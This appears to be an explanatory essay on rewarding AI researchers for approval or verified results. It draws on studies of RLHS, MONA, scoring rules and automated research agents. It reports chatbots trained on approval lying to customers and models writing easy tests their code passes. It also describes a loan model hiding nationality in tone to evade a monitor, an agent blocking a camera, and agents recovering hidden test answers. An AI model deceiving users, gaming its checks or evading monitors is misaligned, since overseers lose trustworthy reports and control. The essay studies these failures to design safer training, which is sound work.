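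Su and colleagues collected nearly 185,000 pairs of reviews and rebuttals from three large machine-learning conferences. They left out the final ratings because reviewers often change their minds during the discussion, so the last score may no longer fit the first review. Authors write rebuttals to persuade, so a model that imitates them may learn some persuasion indirectly. The experiment can't show what a model would learn if it were rewarded for changing a reviewer's mind.

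### Rating advice before and after its consequences

The best evidence that training on approval can teach a model to persuade at the expense of results comes from simulated shopping. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared foresight feedback, a rating given before the consequences of advice are visible, with hindsight feedback, given afterwards. RLHS, or reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's judgments of its outputs.

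In the simulation, a customer wants, for example, the cheapest television with 8K resolution. A shop offers three televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all the features, but the customer has to ask about them. After the conversation, the customer buys one or leaves.

Liang and colleagues defined the customer's true utility so that they could calculate it exactly. It is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one gives a utility of 0.77.

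A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the feedback. It read conversations with two chatbots and chose the one whose service it preferred. With foresight feedback, it made this choice after deciding what to buy but before learning whether the purchase was suitable. With hindsight feedback, it made the choice after learning whether the purchase was suitable. Liang and colleagues then trained chatbots on about 10,000 of these choices for each task.

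Training on foresight feedback taught the chatbot to lie. In one test, it told a customer that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, though its resolution was not specified, and the customer bought it. With one model and training method, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average true utility fell to −0.71. A purchase's utility can't be lower than −1, and only an unsuitable product scores below zero, so at least 71 percent of customers must have bought something that lacked what they needed. With hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was +0.18. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

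They then replaced the simulated customers with 200 people, who shopped with one of two chatbots, using a different base model and training method.

| Average result with human shoppers | Chatbot trained on foresight feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
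| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the point when an acceptance reward would be given, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. Their early ratings correlated with the value they received from the honest chatbot, but not significantly with the value they received from the other one. Collecting more early ratings from the same kind of customer would not have exposed the problem.

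The habits also carried over somewhat to tasks other than shopping. On questions that test whether a model can recognise invented facts, the original model scored 0.57, the version trained on foresight feedback 0.50 and the version trained on hindsight feedback 0.58. On another hallucination benchmark, foresight training lowered the average only from 0.44 to 0.43, while hindsight training raised it to 0.50.

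### Why hindsight changes what is rewarded

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to which beliefs are used to judge the advice. The foresight value of a conversation is the utility the customer expects, given their current beliefs about the products. The hindsight value is the expected utility given a separate account of the products, from a simulator that hasn't read the conversation. The chatbot can influence what the customer does in both cases, but only foresight also lets it raise its score by changing what the customer believes will follow.

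In an invented example, a television has a 30 percent chance of suiting the customer, with a utility of 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot says it is certainly suitable, the customer becomes 95 percent confident and buys it. The foresight value, based on the customer's confidence, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the hindsight value, based on the actual chance, is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot admits the uncertainty, the customer leaves, and both values are 0. The false assurance therefore scores higher than the honest answer under foresight feedback but lower under hindsight feedback.

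The paper also includes a theorem about consequences that arrive over time. Suppose the evaluator sees N steps of consequences after the conversation, each step has a utility between r_min and r_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ less than 1. A comparison of two policies based on those N steps then differs from the full comparison by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and a utility range of 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50. With a large enough N, the evaluator's choices can therefore come as close as desired to those of someone who sees all the consequences.

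The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes the consequences accurately and chooses better outcomes more often. It doesn't cover an AI system that interferes with what the evaluator sees. The designers of MONA, a training method that relies on foresight approval, object that hindsight feedback can reward such interference. The limit also shrinks only because later consequences count for less, but in research the most important consequence may be the last, such as whether a safety method works on a much more capable model.

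Even without interference, partial hindsight failed to expose some false claims. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that only the more expensive one was suitable. The customer bought it and learned that its racks were adjustable, but not that the cheaper model had them too. An AI researcher rewarded for the verified result of a funded project could likewise do well by not mentioning a better project, since the result gives no information about the alternatives.

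Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences because exposing people to real ones would be difficult and sometimes unethical. When the chatbot's own small model simulated them, true utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, which is still positive. This is encouraging for shopping, where the consequence of a purchase is easy to work out from a list of features. To simulate the result of a research project, a model would have to predict the outcome of an experiment nobody has run. In the test by Wen and colleagues, o3 could not do this for pairs of published ideas.

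The experiment's results apply only partly to research proposals. Like the chatbot, an AI researcher may know things about its project that the overseers don't, such as a failed pilot. But the shoppers had only a few minutes and no way to check a claim, whereas overseers can ask for the code and logs or consult another expert. Proposals are also harder to judge in some ways, because a forecast that a method will "probably generalise" may never be plainly false, while a false statement about screen resolution is easy to expose later. A stronger judge than Llama-3.1-70B might also have caught more of the lies during training, giving the chatbot less reason to tell them.

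### An earlier result in doubt

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the answers were correct. After training, the models convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

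A later review of the study's code, posted on the forum LessWrong, reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When the reviewers corrected the bugs in one experiment, they did not find support for the original conclusion. The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on approval teaches models to mislead. The shopping experiments used other models, other tasks and a known measure of utility, so their results don't depend on this study. But the customers in those experiments couldn't see the products, and it remains uncertain how often the effect appears when evaluators have better information.

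### Acceptance as a reward in a product

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has trained a deployed model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model, called Tab, predicts a programmer's next change to the code and suggests it, and the programmer can accept it with one key. The rewards of 0.75 and −0.25 in the earlier example from Jain and his co-authors are simplified. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and other factors. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so it learns from far more decisions than any laboratory could make about research.

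The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of coding, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model seems to have improved its acceptance rate mainly by leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. This is useful in a code editor, since unwanted suggestions are distracting.

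Jain and his co-authors don't report any increase in persuasion, and the product leaves little room for it. A Tab suggestion is just code, with no summary or argument attached, and the programmer can usually see at once whether it is the change they wanted. A research proposal describes work that hasn't been done yet, so the overseer has to rely much more on the description. Even for code, acceptance shows only that the programmer wanted the suggestion at the time. The published figures don't include how much accepted code later turned out to have bugs.

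## Does rewarding verified results remove the incentive to persuade?

An AI researcher with an outcome reward still needs its overseers' approval, because a rejected proposal normally has no result. Let a be the chance that overseers accept a proposal, and p the chance that the project succeeds if someone carries it out. If the reward is 1 for a verified success and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is a × p. In the invented example, the expected reward is now 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for proposal A and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for proposal B, so the better project has the higher expected reward.

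Unlike an acceptance reward, a reward for verified results also encourages better research. Doubling proposal B's chance of success raises its expected reward from 0.14 to 0.28. But doubling proposal A's chance of acceptance to 0.8 also doubles its expected reward, from 0.24 to 0.48, even if the AI researcher has only rewritten the summary.

Advocacy pressure, measured as the gain from each extra unit of acceptance probability, is 1 under an acceptance reward and p under this outcome reward. Switching to the outcome reward reduces the pressure by 40 percent for A and 80 percent for B, but removes it completely only for a project that has no chance of succeeding.

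The better project doesn't always earn more, either. If A looked so unfamiliar that overseers accepted it only 20 percent of the time, it would earn 0.12, less than B. The AI researcher would then learn to propose B, the worse project, because overseers accept it more often.

### Charging for failure

A developer can further reduce the pressure to persuade by subtracting c from the AI researcher's reward when a project fails. This differs from a penalty for rejection, since a rejected proposal still earns 0. The gain from each extra unit of acceptance probability becomes p − c(1 − p). With c = 0.5, it is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for A and 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 for B. The AI researcher gains from acceptance only if p exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 1/3 here, so it does better if overseers reject B. The overseers would prefer that it not submit B at all, since they then wouldn't have to read it.

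This charge gives the AI researcher a share of the loss. Without it, the researcher has a reason to get something funded even when doing nothing would be better, the same reason the adviser has in Che and colleagues' pandering model.

The right value of c depends on the overseers' costs and benefits. Suppose a success is worth V to them and a project costs K. They gain V − K from a success and lose K from a failure. If a success earns the AI researcher 1, the matching penalty is c = K/(V − K). The AI researcher then gains from acceptance exactly when the overseers gain from funding the project, which is when p exceeds K/V. For example, a penalty of 0.5 is right if a success is worth three times what the project costs.

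K should include the net benefit the overseers could have gained by using the money and computing time elsewhere. If V is 3 and K would otherwise be 1, but the same resources would have produced a net benefit of 0.5 elsewhere, K should be 1.5. The penalty should then be 1, and only projects with at least an even chance of success are worth funding.

Using one value of c for every project works only if the projects have similar costs and benefits. When they differ, the developer could base the reward on each project's net benefit, so that a large success earns more than a small one. Someone would then have to estimate what each result is worth, which is much harder than checking whether it passed a threshold.

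### Asking for forecasts

Overseers might instead ask the AI researcher for each project's chance of success, fund the project with the best forecast and reward accuracy. The standard tool for this in economics and statistics is a scoring rule, which scores a forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a lower expected score.

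The quadratic rule is strictly proper. Its score is twice the probability forecast for the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. For a project with chance p of success, an honest forecast has an expected score of p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.52 for A and 0.68 for B, which scores higher because its likely failure is easier to predict.

If overseers fund only the project with the highest forecast chance of success, only that forecast receives a score. An AI researcher that reports both forecasts honestly gets A funded and expects a score of 0.52. If it falsely claims that A has a 10 percent chance and honestly reports B's 20 percent, the overseers fund B, and it expects a score of 0.68. Rewarding accuracy therefore gives the researcher a reason to steer overseers towards a project that will probably fail, because its outcome is easier to predict.

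*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from a decision market, where traders forecast what would happen under each option and the decision maker uses the final forecasts to choose. Traders earn a score for improving on the previous forecast. Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets in 1999, suggested cancelling all trades on the options not chosen.

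In the example, a company chooses between solar and wind power. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader says so, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The false claim about wind doesn't reduce these earnings because, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out, trading on an option that nobody carries out has no financial effect on the trader.

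Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They proved that if a decision maker always chooses the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can reliably induce an expert to reveal the best option and forecast its result honestly. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it gives no extra credit for a success. For decisions with only a good and a bad outcome, they found asymmetric rules that work, but these don't guarantee honest forecasts for the other options.

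### Trying rejected proposals at random

Chen and colleagues prove that for honesty about every option to be the only way to maximise an expert's expected score, every option must have a positive chance of selection, whatever the experts forecast. They require a forecast's expected score not to depend on how the decision maker chooses. They also assume that experts maximise their expected score, already have their beliefs and don't care which option the decision maker chooses. If the decision maker never tries an option, two experts who disagree only about that option have the same expected score for any given report, so the score can't induce both to be honest.

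It is also enough for each option to have a positive chance of being chosen, if the decision maker divides each score by that chance. Suppose overseers fund the project with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and the other project 10 percent of the time. An honest forecaster expects 0.9 × 0.52/0.9 from A and 0.1 × 0.68/0.1 from B, a total of 1.20. Falsely lowering A's forecast to 10 percent reduces its expected score from 0.52 to 0.02, and the total to 0.70. Changing the decision no longer helps the forecaster, because scores from the less likely choice are given more weight.

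With a single expert, a few scoring rules don't require the decision maker to try every option for some forecasts. This exception is of little practical use, because Chen and colleagues prove that each such forecast has another arbitrarily close to it for which the decision maker must try them all.

The same method can remove advocacy pressure from an outcome reward. Suppose overseers carry out every accepted proposal and a random 5 percent of rejected ones. A success earns 1 if they had accepted the proposal and 1/0.05 = 20 if they had rejected it. The expected reward is ap + (1 − a) × 0.05 × 20p, which equals p, the chance of success, whatever the chance of acceptance, a. The expected reward is then 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, however persuasive their summaries are. Any penalty for failure would need the same weighting. Without the weighting, the random trials would reduce the expected gain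 from acceptance only from p to 0.95p.

Overseers have to fund some projects they think are bad. Some of these will turn out well, since overseers reject A 60 percent of the time, but others may be dangerous. If overseers exclude dangerous proposals from the draw, those proposals can earn a reward only by being accepted, and the incentive to persuade returns where persuasion could do the most harm. Making trials rarer means funding fewer of these projects, but it also makes the rewards larger and more erratic. If the chance of a trial were 1 percent, a successful trial would have to earn 100.

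### Giving the AI researcher a share

Overseers who can't accept random funding could ask only for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues suggest paying an expert a percentage of the profit, which makes the expert want the most profitable option. The decision maker can then follow every recommendation, without random trials.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out what other rewards are possible. In their model, a decision maker has at least two options and always follows an expert's recommendation. The expert knows more than the decision maker about the likely outcomes and cares only about the reward. The reward can depend on the expert's forecast and on what happens, but not on what would have happened under another option.

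They show that, apart from edge cases, a reward that never discourages an honest report must take the form m × y + k, where y is the value of the outcome to the decision maker. Both m and k may depend on the forecast, but m can't be negative. The expert in effect owns m shares in the project. Such a reward can provide a strict incentive to recommend the best option and to report its expected value honestly. It can't do the same for any other feature of the outcome, such as its riskiness, because two forecasts with the same expected value must earn the same expected reward. A developer who also rewarded an accurate forecast of the risk would encourage the expert to recommend projects whose risk is easy to forecast.

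Letting the AI researcher buy shares in a project can reveal the expected value as well as the best option. Suppose a full share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and buying m shares costs m²/2, so each additional fraction costs more than the last. An AI researcher that believes the chance of success is p does best to buy p shares. If it gives A a 60 percent chance and B a 20 percent chance, it would buy 0.6 shares of A for an expected gain of 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18, or 0.2 shares of B for an expected gain of 0.02. It therefore recommends A, and the size of its purchase reveals its forecast. Exaggerating by buying 0.9 shares of A would reduce its expected gain to 0.135.

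The earlier reward of 1 for success and −0.5 for failure is a simpler case. If V is 3 and K is 1, the overseers gain 2 from a success and lose 1 from a failure, so the AI researcher's reward is half their net benefit. A fixed share encourages an honest recommendation but not a separate forecast.

The theorem assumes that the decision maker follows every recommendation. If overseers sometimes reject good advice, the AI researcher has a reason to argue for it. A share doesn't remove the incentive to persuade, but it ties that incentive to the overseers' own gain.

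Oesterheld and Conitzer's results for several experts also limit how a developer could reward a critic. Unless the other experts' reports already rule out some possibilities, no expert should be able to profit from the failure of the decision maker's project. A critic rewarded whenever a funded project failed would benefit if overseers funded a bad one. The developer could instead give the critic a share in the overseers' net benefit, so that the critic gains from preventing bad projects and from letting good ones through.

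### Making forecasters compete

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) found a way to reward accurate forecasts while always choosing the best option. The method uses at least two forecasters and rewards each one with its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. The decision maker takes the most favourable forecast for each option, then chooses the option that looks best.

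Suppose two forecasters are honest about A and B. Overseers fund A, and both forecasts have an expected score of 0.52. Each forecaster's reward is its score minus its rival's, so both receive 0. Getting B funded would raise both scores to 0.68 but leave both rewards at 0, so neither forecaster gains by steering the decision. Now suppose both claim that A has only a 10 percent chance. If one switches to the honest 60 percent, the overseers fund A. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.52 and the false one 0.02, so the honest forecaster expects to gain 0.50 and its rival expects to lose 0.50.

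Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium and that the decision maker chooses the best option in every equilibrium. Forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about the chosen option and no incentive to lie about the others. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve this result, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

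Random trials can extend the strict incentive to other options. Competition has an advantage here over the method of Chen and colleagues, because the decision maker needs to randomise only among options that would be acceptable if the true probabilities were known. The overseers could therefore learn about some rejected projects without funding a catastrophic one.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training method that let the model improve its forecasts' scores by changing the decision. Without competition, the model's accuracy across all actions rose and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. When the model competed with an identical copy or with a slightly different version of its own forecast, accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. Competition between slightly different forecasts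 also reduced manipulation in a model that had already learned to manipulate, and did so faster than simply removing the incentive.

The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. A proposal's author may know about a failed pilot that no rival has seen, so the main theorem doesn't cover the case that matters most to overseers. The experiment with slightly different forecasts is encouraging, but those differences came from random changes within a single model, not from private evidence.

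The forecasters must also care only about their scores. An AI researcher with a share in its own project cares about the decision too. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2012) studies this conflict using the example of a division head who forecasts demand for a new product and gains influence if the company develops it. The remedy is to pay the expert by a proper scoring rule, minus whatever the expert gains from the resulting decision. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule in this model has this form, though the model assumes that demand doesn't depend on the decision.

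The company has to know exactly how much the division head gains. A developer knows the rewards in its own training code and could subtract them, or use separate models as forecasters. But the developer may not know what other preferences a model has picked up in training. Boutilier shows that when the expert's interest is only partly known, the possible loss from misreporting depends on how large the uncertainty is.

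### When the overseers are wrong

Persuasion can help overseers when the AI researcher has a more accurate estimate of a project's chances than they do. Suppose they think A has a 25 percent chance of succeeding when the true figure is 60 percent. With V at 3 and K at 1, they would reject the project and miss out on an expected net benefit of 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8. An AI researcher that changed their minds would serve their interests, and its half share of that benefit would give it an expected reward of 0.4.

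But the AI researcher would earn the same 0.4 whether it persuaded the overseers with a sound pilot experiment or an invented one. Checking the final result doesn't show whether the argument for the project was honest. If the AI researcher invents the pilot, the overseers get a good project but lose control of the decision, because they would have approved a bad project on the same evidence.

They need that control partly because the reward may leave out something they care about. Suppose A's success also has an unmeasured side effect that reduces the overseers' benefit by 2. The project's expected net benefit is then 0.6 × (3 − 2) − 1 = −0.4, so they should reject it, but the AI researcher still expects to earn 0.4 if they accept. Hudson notes that rewarding an expert in proportion to the decision maker's utility requires specifying that utility, which is often difficult. Such a reward can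 also fail when an outcome changes what the decision maker values or their ability to report it. In these cases, the overseers' only protection may be their freedom to reject a project.

Training could also spread persuasion from good projects to bad ones. The formula p − c(1 − p) gives the incentive for a single proposal, but a policy may learn a general habit, such as writing confident summaries. Suppose half its proposals are like A and half like B, and confident summaries raise the acceptance of both by 0.1. With c at 0.5, the habit raises the expected reward by 0.04 on each proposal like A and lowers it by 0.02 on each one like B, an average gain of 0.01. Training would reinforce the habit even though it leads overseers to fund more bad projects. With enough training, the policy might learn to use confident summaries only for proposals like A, but it would need to tell which projects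 are likely to succeed.

### When penalties are limited

A penalty after the decision might not make the AI researcher honest beforehand. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models several applicants competing for one prize, such as a grant. Each applicant privately knows how much value they would create and makes a claim about it. The funder later learns the winner's true value but can take back only a fraction of the prize, because the winner has already spent part of it or might win in court.

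If the highest claim wins, everyone makes the highest possible claim, so the funder is in effect choosing at random. An applicant with little to offer almost never wins by being honest, but exaggerating gives them a real chance, and they keep part of the prize even if they lose the rest. Better applicants then have to exaggerate too.

To keep applicants honest, the funder has to give weak ones a reasonable chance of winning. If the funder can take back a fraction d of the prize, an honest applicant must win at least 1 − d times as often as someone making the claim most likely to win. Suppose d is 0.4, an honest low claim wins 10 percent of the time, and a high claim wins 50 percent. Lying is then worth an average of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the prize, and honesty only 0.1. If high claims still win half the time, low claims must win at least 30 percent of the time to remove the incentive to lie.

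With many applicants, the funder does best to shortlist everyone who claims to be above a threshold, add a fraction of those who don't, and draw the winner at random. With few applicants, the funder should pick the applicant with the highest claim, but set a minimum and a maximum for claims. Beyond a certain number, more applicants don't help the funder.

A developer can set any penalty in the training code, but the training method may limit its effect. If seven of eight proposals in a group receive 0 and the other receives a penalty, the usual formula gives the penalized proposal a weight of about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. This is because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the penalty.

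Checking more often can make up for weak penalties. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider students who report their own scores on a home exam and might have to retake it under supervision. Suppose a student who would really score 0 claims a score of t. The student receives t if nobody checks and −x if a check exposes the lie. The lie gains nothing on average if the teacher checks with a probability of at least t/(t + x). For a claim of 0.6, that minimum is 37.5 percent if x is 1 and 100 percent if x is 0. The teacher could check less often by giving everyone a minimum grade, which makes honesty more attractive but overstates the ability of weak students. Meir and colleagues prove that if grades can't be negative and some students deserve a 0, the teacher can avoid this bias only by checking everyone.

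These calculations assume that a check reveals whether the claim was true. A failed project doesn't reveal whether the AI researcher exaggerated its chances, because a project with an honest 60 percent forecast still fails 40 percent of the time. A large penalty for failure would therefore deter honest proposals as well. If c were 2, A's expected reward once accepted would be 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the AI researcher would do better to withhold it. Penalties can be much larger for statements that can be disproved from a log, such as a claim that a pilot experiment succeeded, because an honest AI researcher would rarely incur them.

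## Can verified results be gamed?

The case for outcome rewards so far relies on the assumptions that the check measures what the overseers want and that the AI researcher can't influence it. Both are risky because researchers usually help design the tests of their own work. They pick the dataset, the method to compare against and the measure of success.

Suppose proposal B has a 20 percent chance of passing a demanding test but a 90 percent chance of passing an easy one. If a success earns 1, choosing the easy test raises the funded project's expected reward from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Adding a penalty of 0.5 for failure increases the gain to 1.05, because the easy test also makes the penalty less likely.

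*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues in detail against outcome rewards because of problems like this. In a single-step reward hack, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn the reward only in combination, such as writing an easy test and then writing poor code that passes it. Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to detect, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones and reinforcement learning can find long plans that no human understands.

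### Rewarding one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it. If r_i is the reward at step i, the policy chooses its action to maximise the expected value of

r_i + γ × r_(i+1) + γ² × r_(i+2) + …

up to the last step, where γ is a discount on later rewards. This is how the choice of an easy test gets credit for the code that later passes it.

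MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops all the later terms. The policy chooses its action to maximise

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The approval is a forecast of how much the action will help in the rest of the task, made without seeing what follows. The policy can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful.

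MONA is therefore a kind of acceptance reward, given at every step. An AI researcher that proposed an evaluation would receive only the overseers' rating of that evaluation as its reward for that step. If its method later passed the evaluation, that result wouldn't make the researcher more likely to choose the same evaluation in future.

Farquhar and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 identifies what an agent has an incentive to control under each training method. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by setting that quantity directly. This requires a causal path from the agent's action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the current state, which affects later states, and all later rewards count. The agent has an incentive to control every current and future state and reward. Under MONA,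 only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the current state, but no later states or rewards.

The agent still has an incentive to control the approval, so MONA doesn't remove the pressure to persuade. The theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because a policy could still find a multi-step hack by accident or carry one over from other training.

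### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial tasks, giving both methods the same rewards at each step. The two tasks with language models used Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first task, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten test cases and then wrote a program. Another model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. If the task were to write a program that checks whether a triangle has two equal sides, for instance, every test might use a triangle that does, and a program that always answered "true" would pass.

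This model earned high rewards but did badly on good tests that it hadn't written. The MONA model earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. Both models tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little room to improve. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

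The second task was to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time.

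With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. It conveyed nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on it.

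Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide the information. In one run, they accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone.

The camera task used a simple grid instead of a language model. An agent earned a reward of 1 for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The episode ended when a camera detected a block entering the hole. An agent trained to look many steps ahead blocked the camera's view with one block, then collected the reward for both blocks. An agent trained with MONA pushed one block into the hole, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the MONA agent needed to look somewhat further ahead to do the task well, but it could still do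 so without blocking the camera.

### Approval computed from outcomes

A developer might try replacing the overseer's forecasts with measured results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model, which didn't learn during training, read each rewritten application and made the decision. Its score then served as the approval for the rewrite.

The multi-step hack returned. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality. It learned this because the approval was based on an outcome that rewarded using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval has to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

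The forecasts can still take a lot of work. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could hire a research team or open a prediction market to judge an action. But a market could bring back the hack. Traders on the loan task might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and bid up the approval without telling the overseer why.

### What overseers can't foresee

Paul Christiano proposed a similar approach in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*. He imagines an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't pursue a goal of its own, and any concern it shows for the future comes from Hugh's ratings.

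Christiano concedes that such an agent may miss the best action, since some actions have consequences that Hugh would welcome but can't anticipate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. Training on outcomes was safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly.

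How much performance MONA gives up depends on how accurate the overseer's forecasts are. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's approval equals the future reward expected under that policy. If the approval instead equals the reward a particular expert would expect to earn from that point on, MONA does at least as well as that expert. In research, overseers often fall far short of both standards. The experts in the earlier test of published ideas did no better than chance at picking the better of two methods.

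MONA also doesn't prevent any single-step hack, including persuasion. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain its action before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely. For an AI researcher, the explanation is the proposal, so the pressure to advocate for it is as strong as under any other reward for acceptance.

Breaking the work into smaller steps helps, because an overseer can judge one experiment more reliably than a year's research programme. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate each one accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage in any one of them. They developed MONA for systems whose plans humans can no longer follow, and advised against using it on the systems of 2025 because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

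### Which failure does hindsight fix?

Liang and colleagues found that hindsight feedback made shopping advice more honest than immediate ratings did, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. Farquhar and colleagues reply that lying to a customer is a single-step hack. They would keep foresight feedback and deal with such lies through scalable oversight, which gives overseers better tools, often including other AI models, for judging an answer. They argue that this will be safer for future superhuman models, because hindsight feedback rewards a model for making the outcome look good.

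The two sets of experiments are compatible because different things could go wrong in each. In the shop, the chatbot could mislead the customer but couldn't change the products, so showing the customer the facts helped. In the loan task, the measure of success was wrong because it rewarded the use of nationality. Showing an overseer that a summary had led to a "correct" decision would have made the problem worse.

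An AI researcher might invent a successful pilot experiment to win approval. Hindsight helps here, because a later independent result would often expose the weak project. The researcher might also propose a test that its method is sure to pass. The later result would then hide the weakness, but MONA helps in this case. A developer could use both by having overseers rate the researcher's choice of test on its merits and basing the outcome reward on a test that someone else chose.

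Several groups have recorded what research agents do when working towards a score, which gives some evidence of how often they exploit their tests. Most of these groups prompted the agents to raise the score but did not train them on it, so the findings show how current models behave before an outcome reward has reinforced any of that behaviour.

### A high score and several shortcuts

In Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak models teaching stronger ones, a server outside the agents' control scored their work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that reaching a score of 0.97 took 800 hours of agent work and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

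The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so the strong model didn't need its teacher. In coding, they worked out which model had written each program and which models tended to be right, and they tested programs by running them. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Others recovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

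Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these hacks, although they had worked hard to make the tasks resistant. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic reports that its staff detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so the hacks don't explain the 0.97.

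Testing on somewhat different data didn't always expose methods that exploited patterns in the dataset. In mathematics and coding, such methods also worked on test questions that came from another source or were harder. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying each method on entirely new datasets. They moved two methods to new tasks, and the second scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding. That method relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much weaker in coding.

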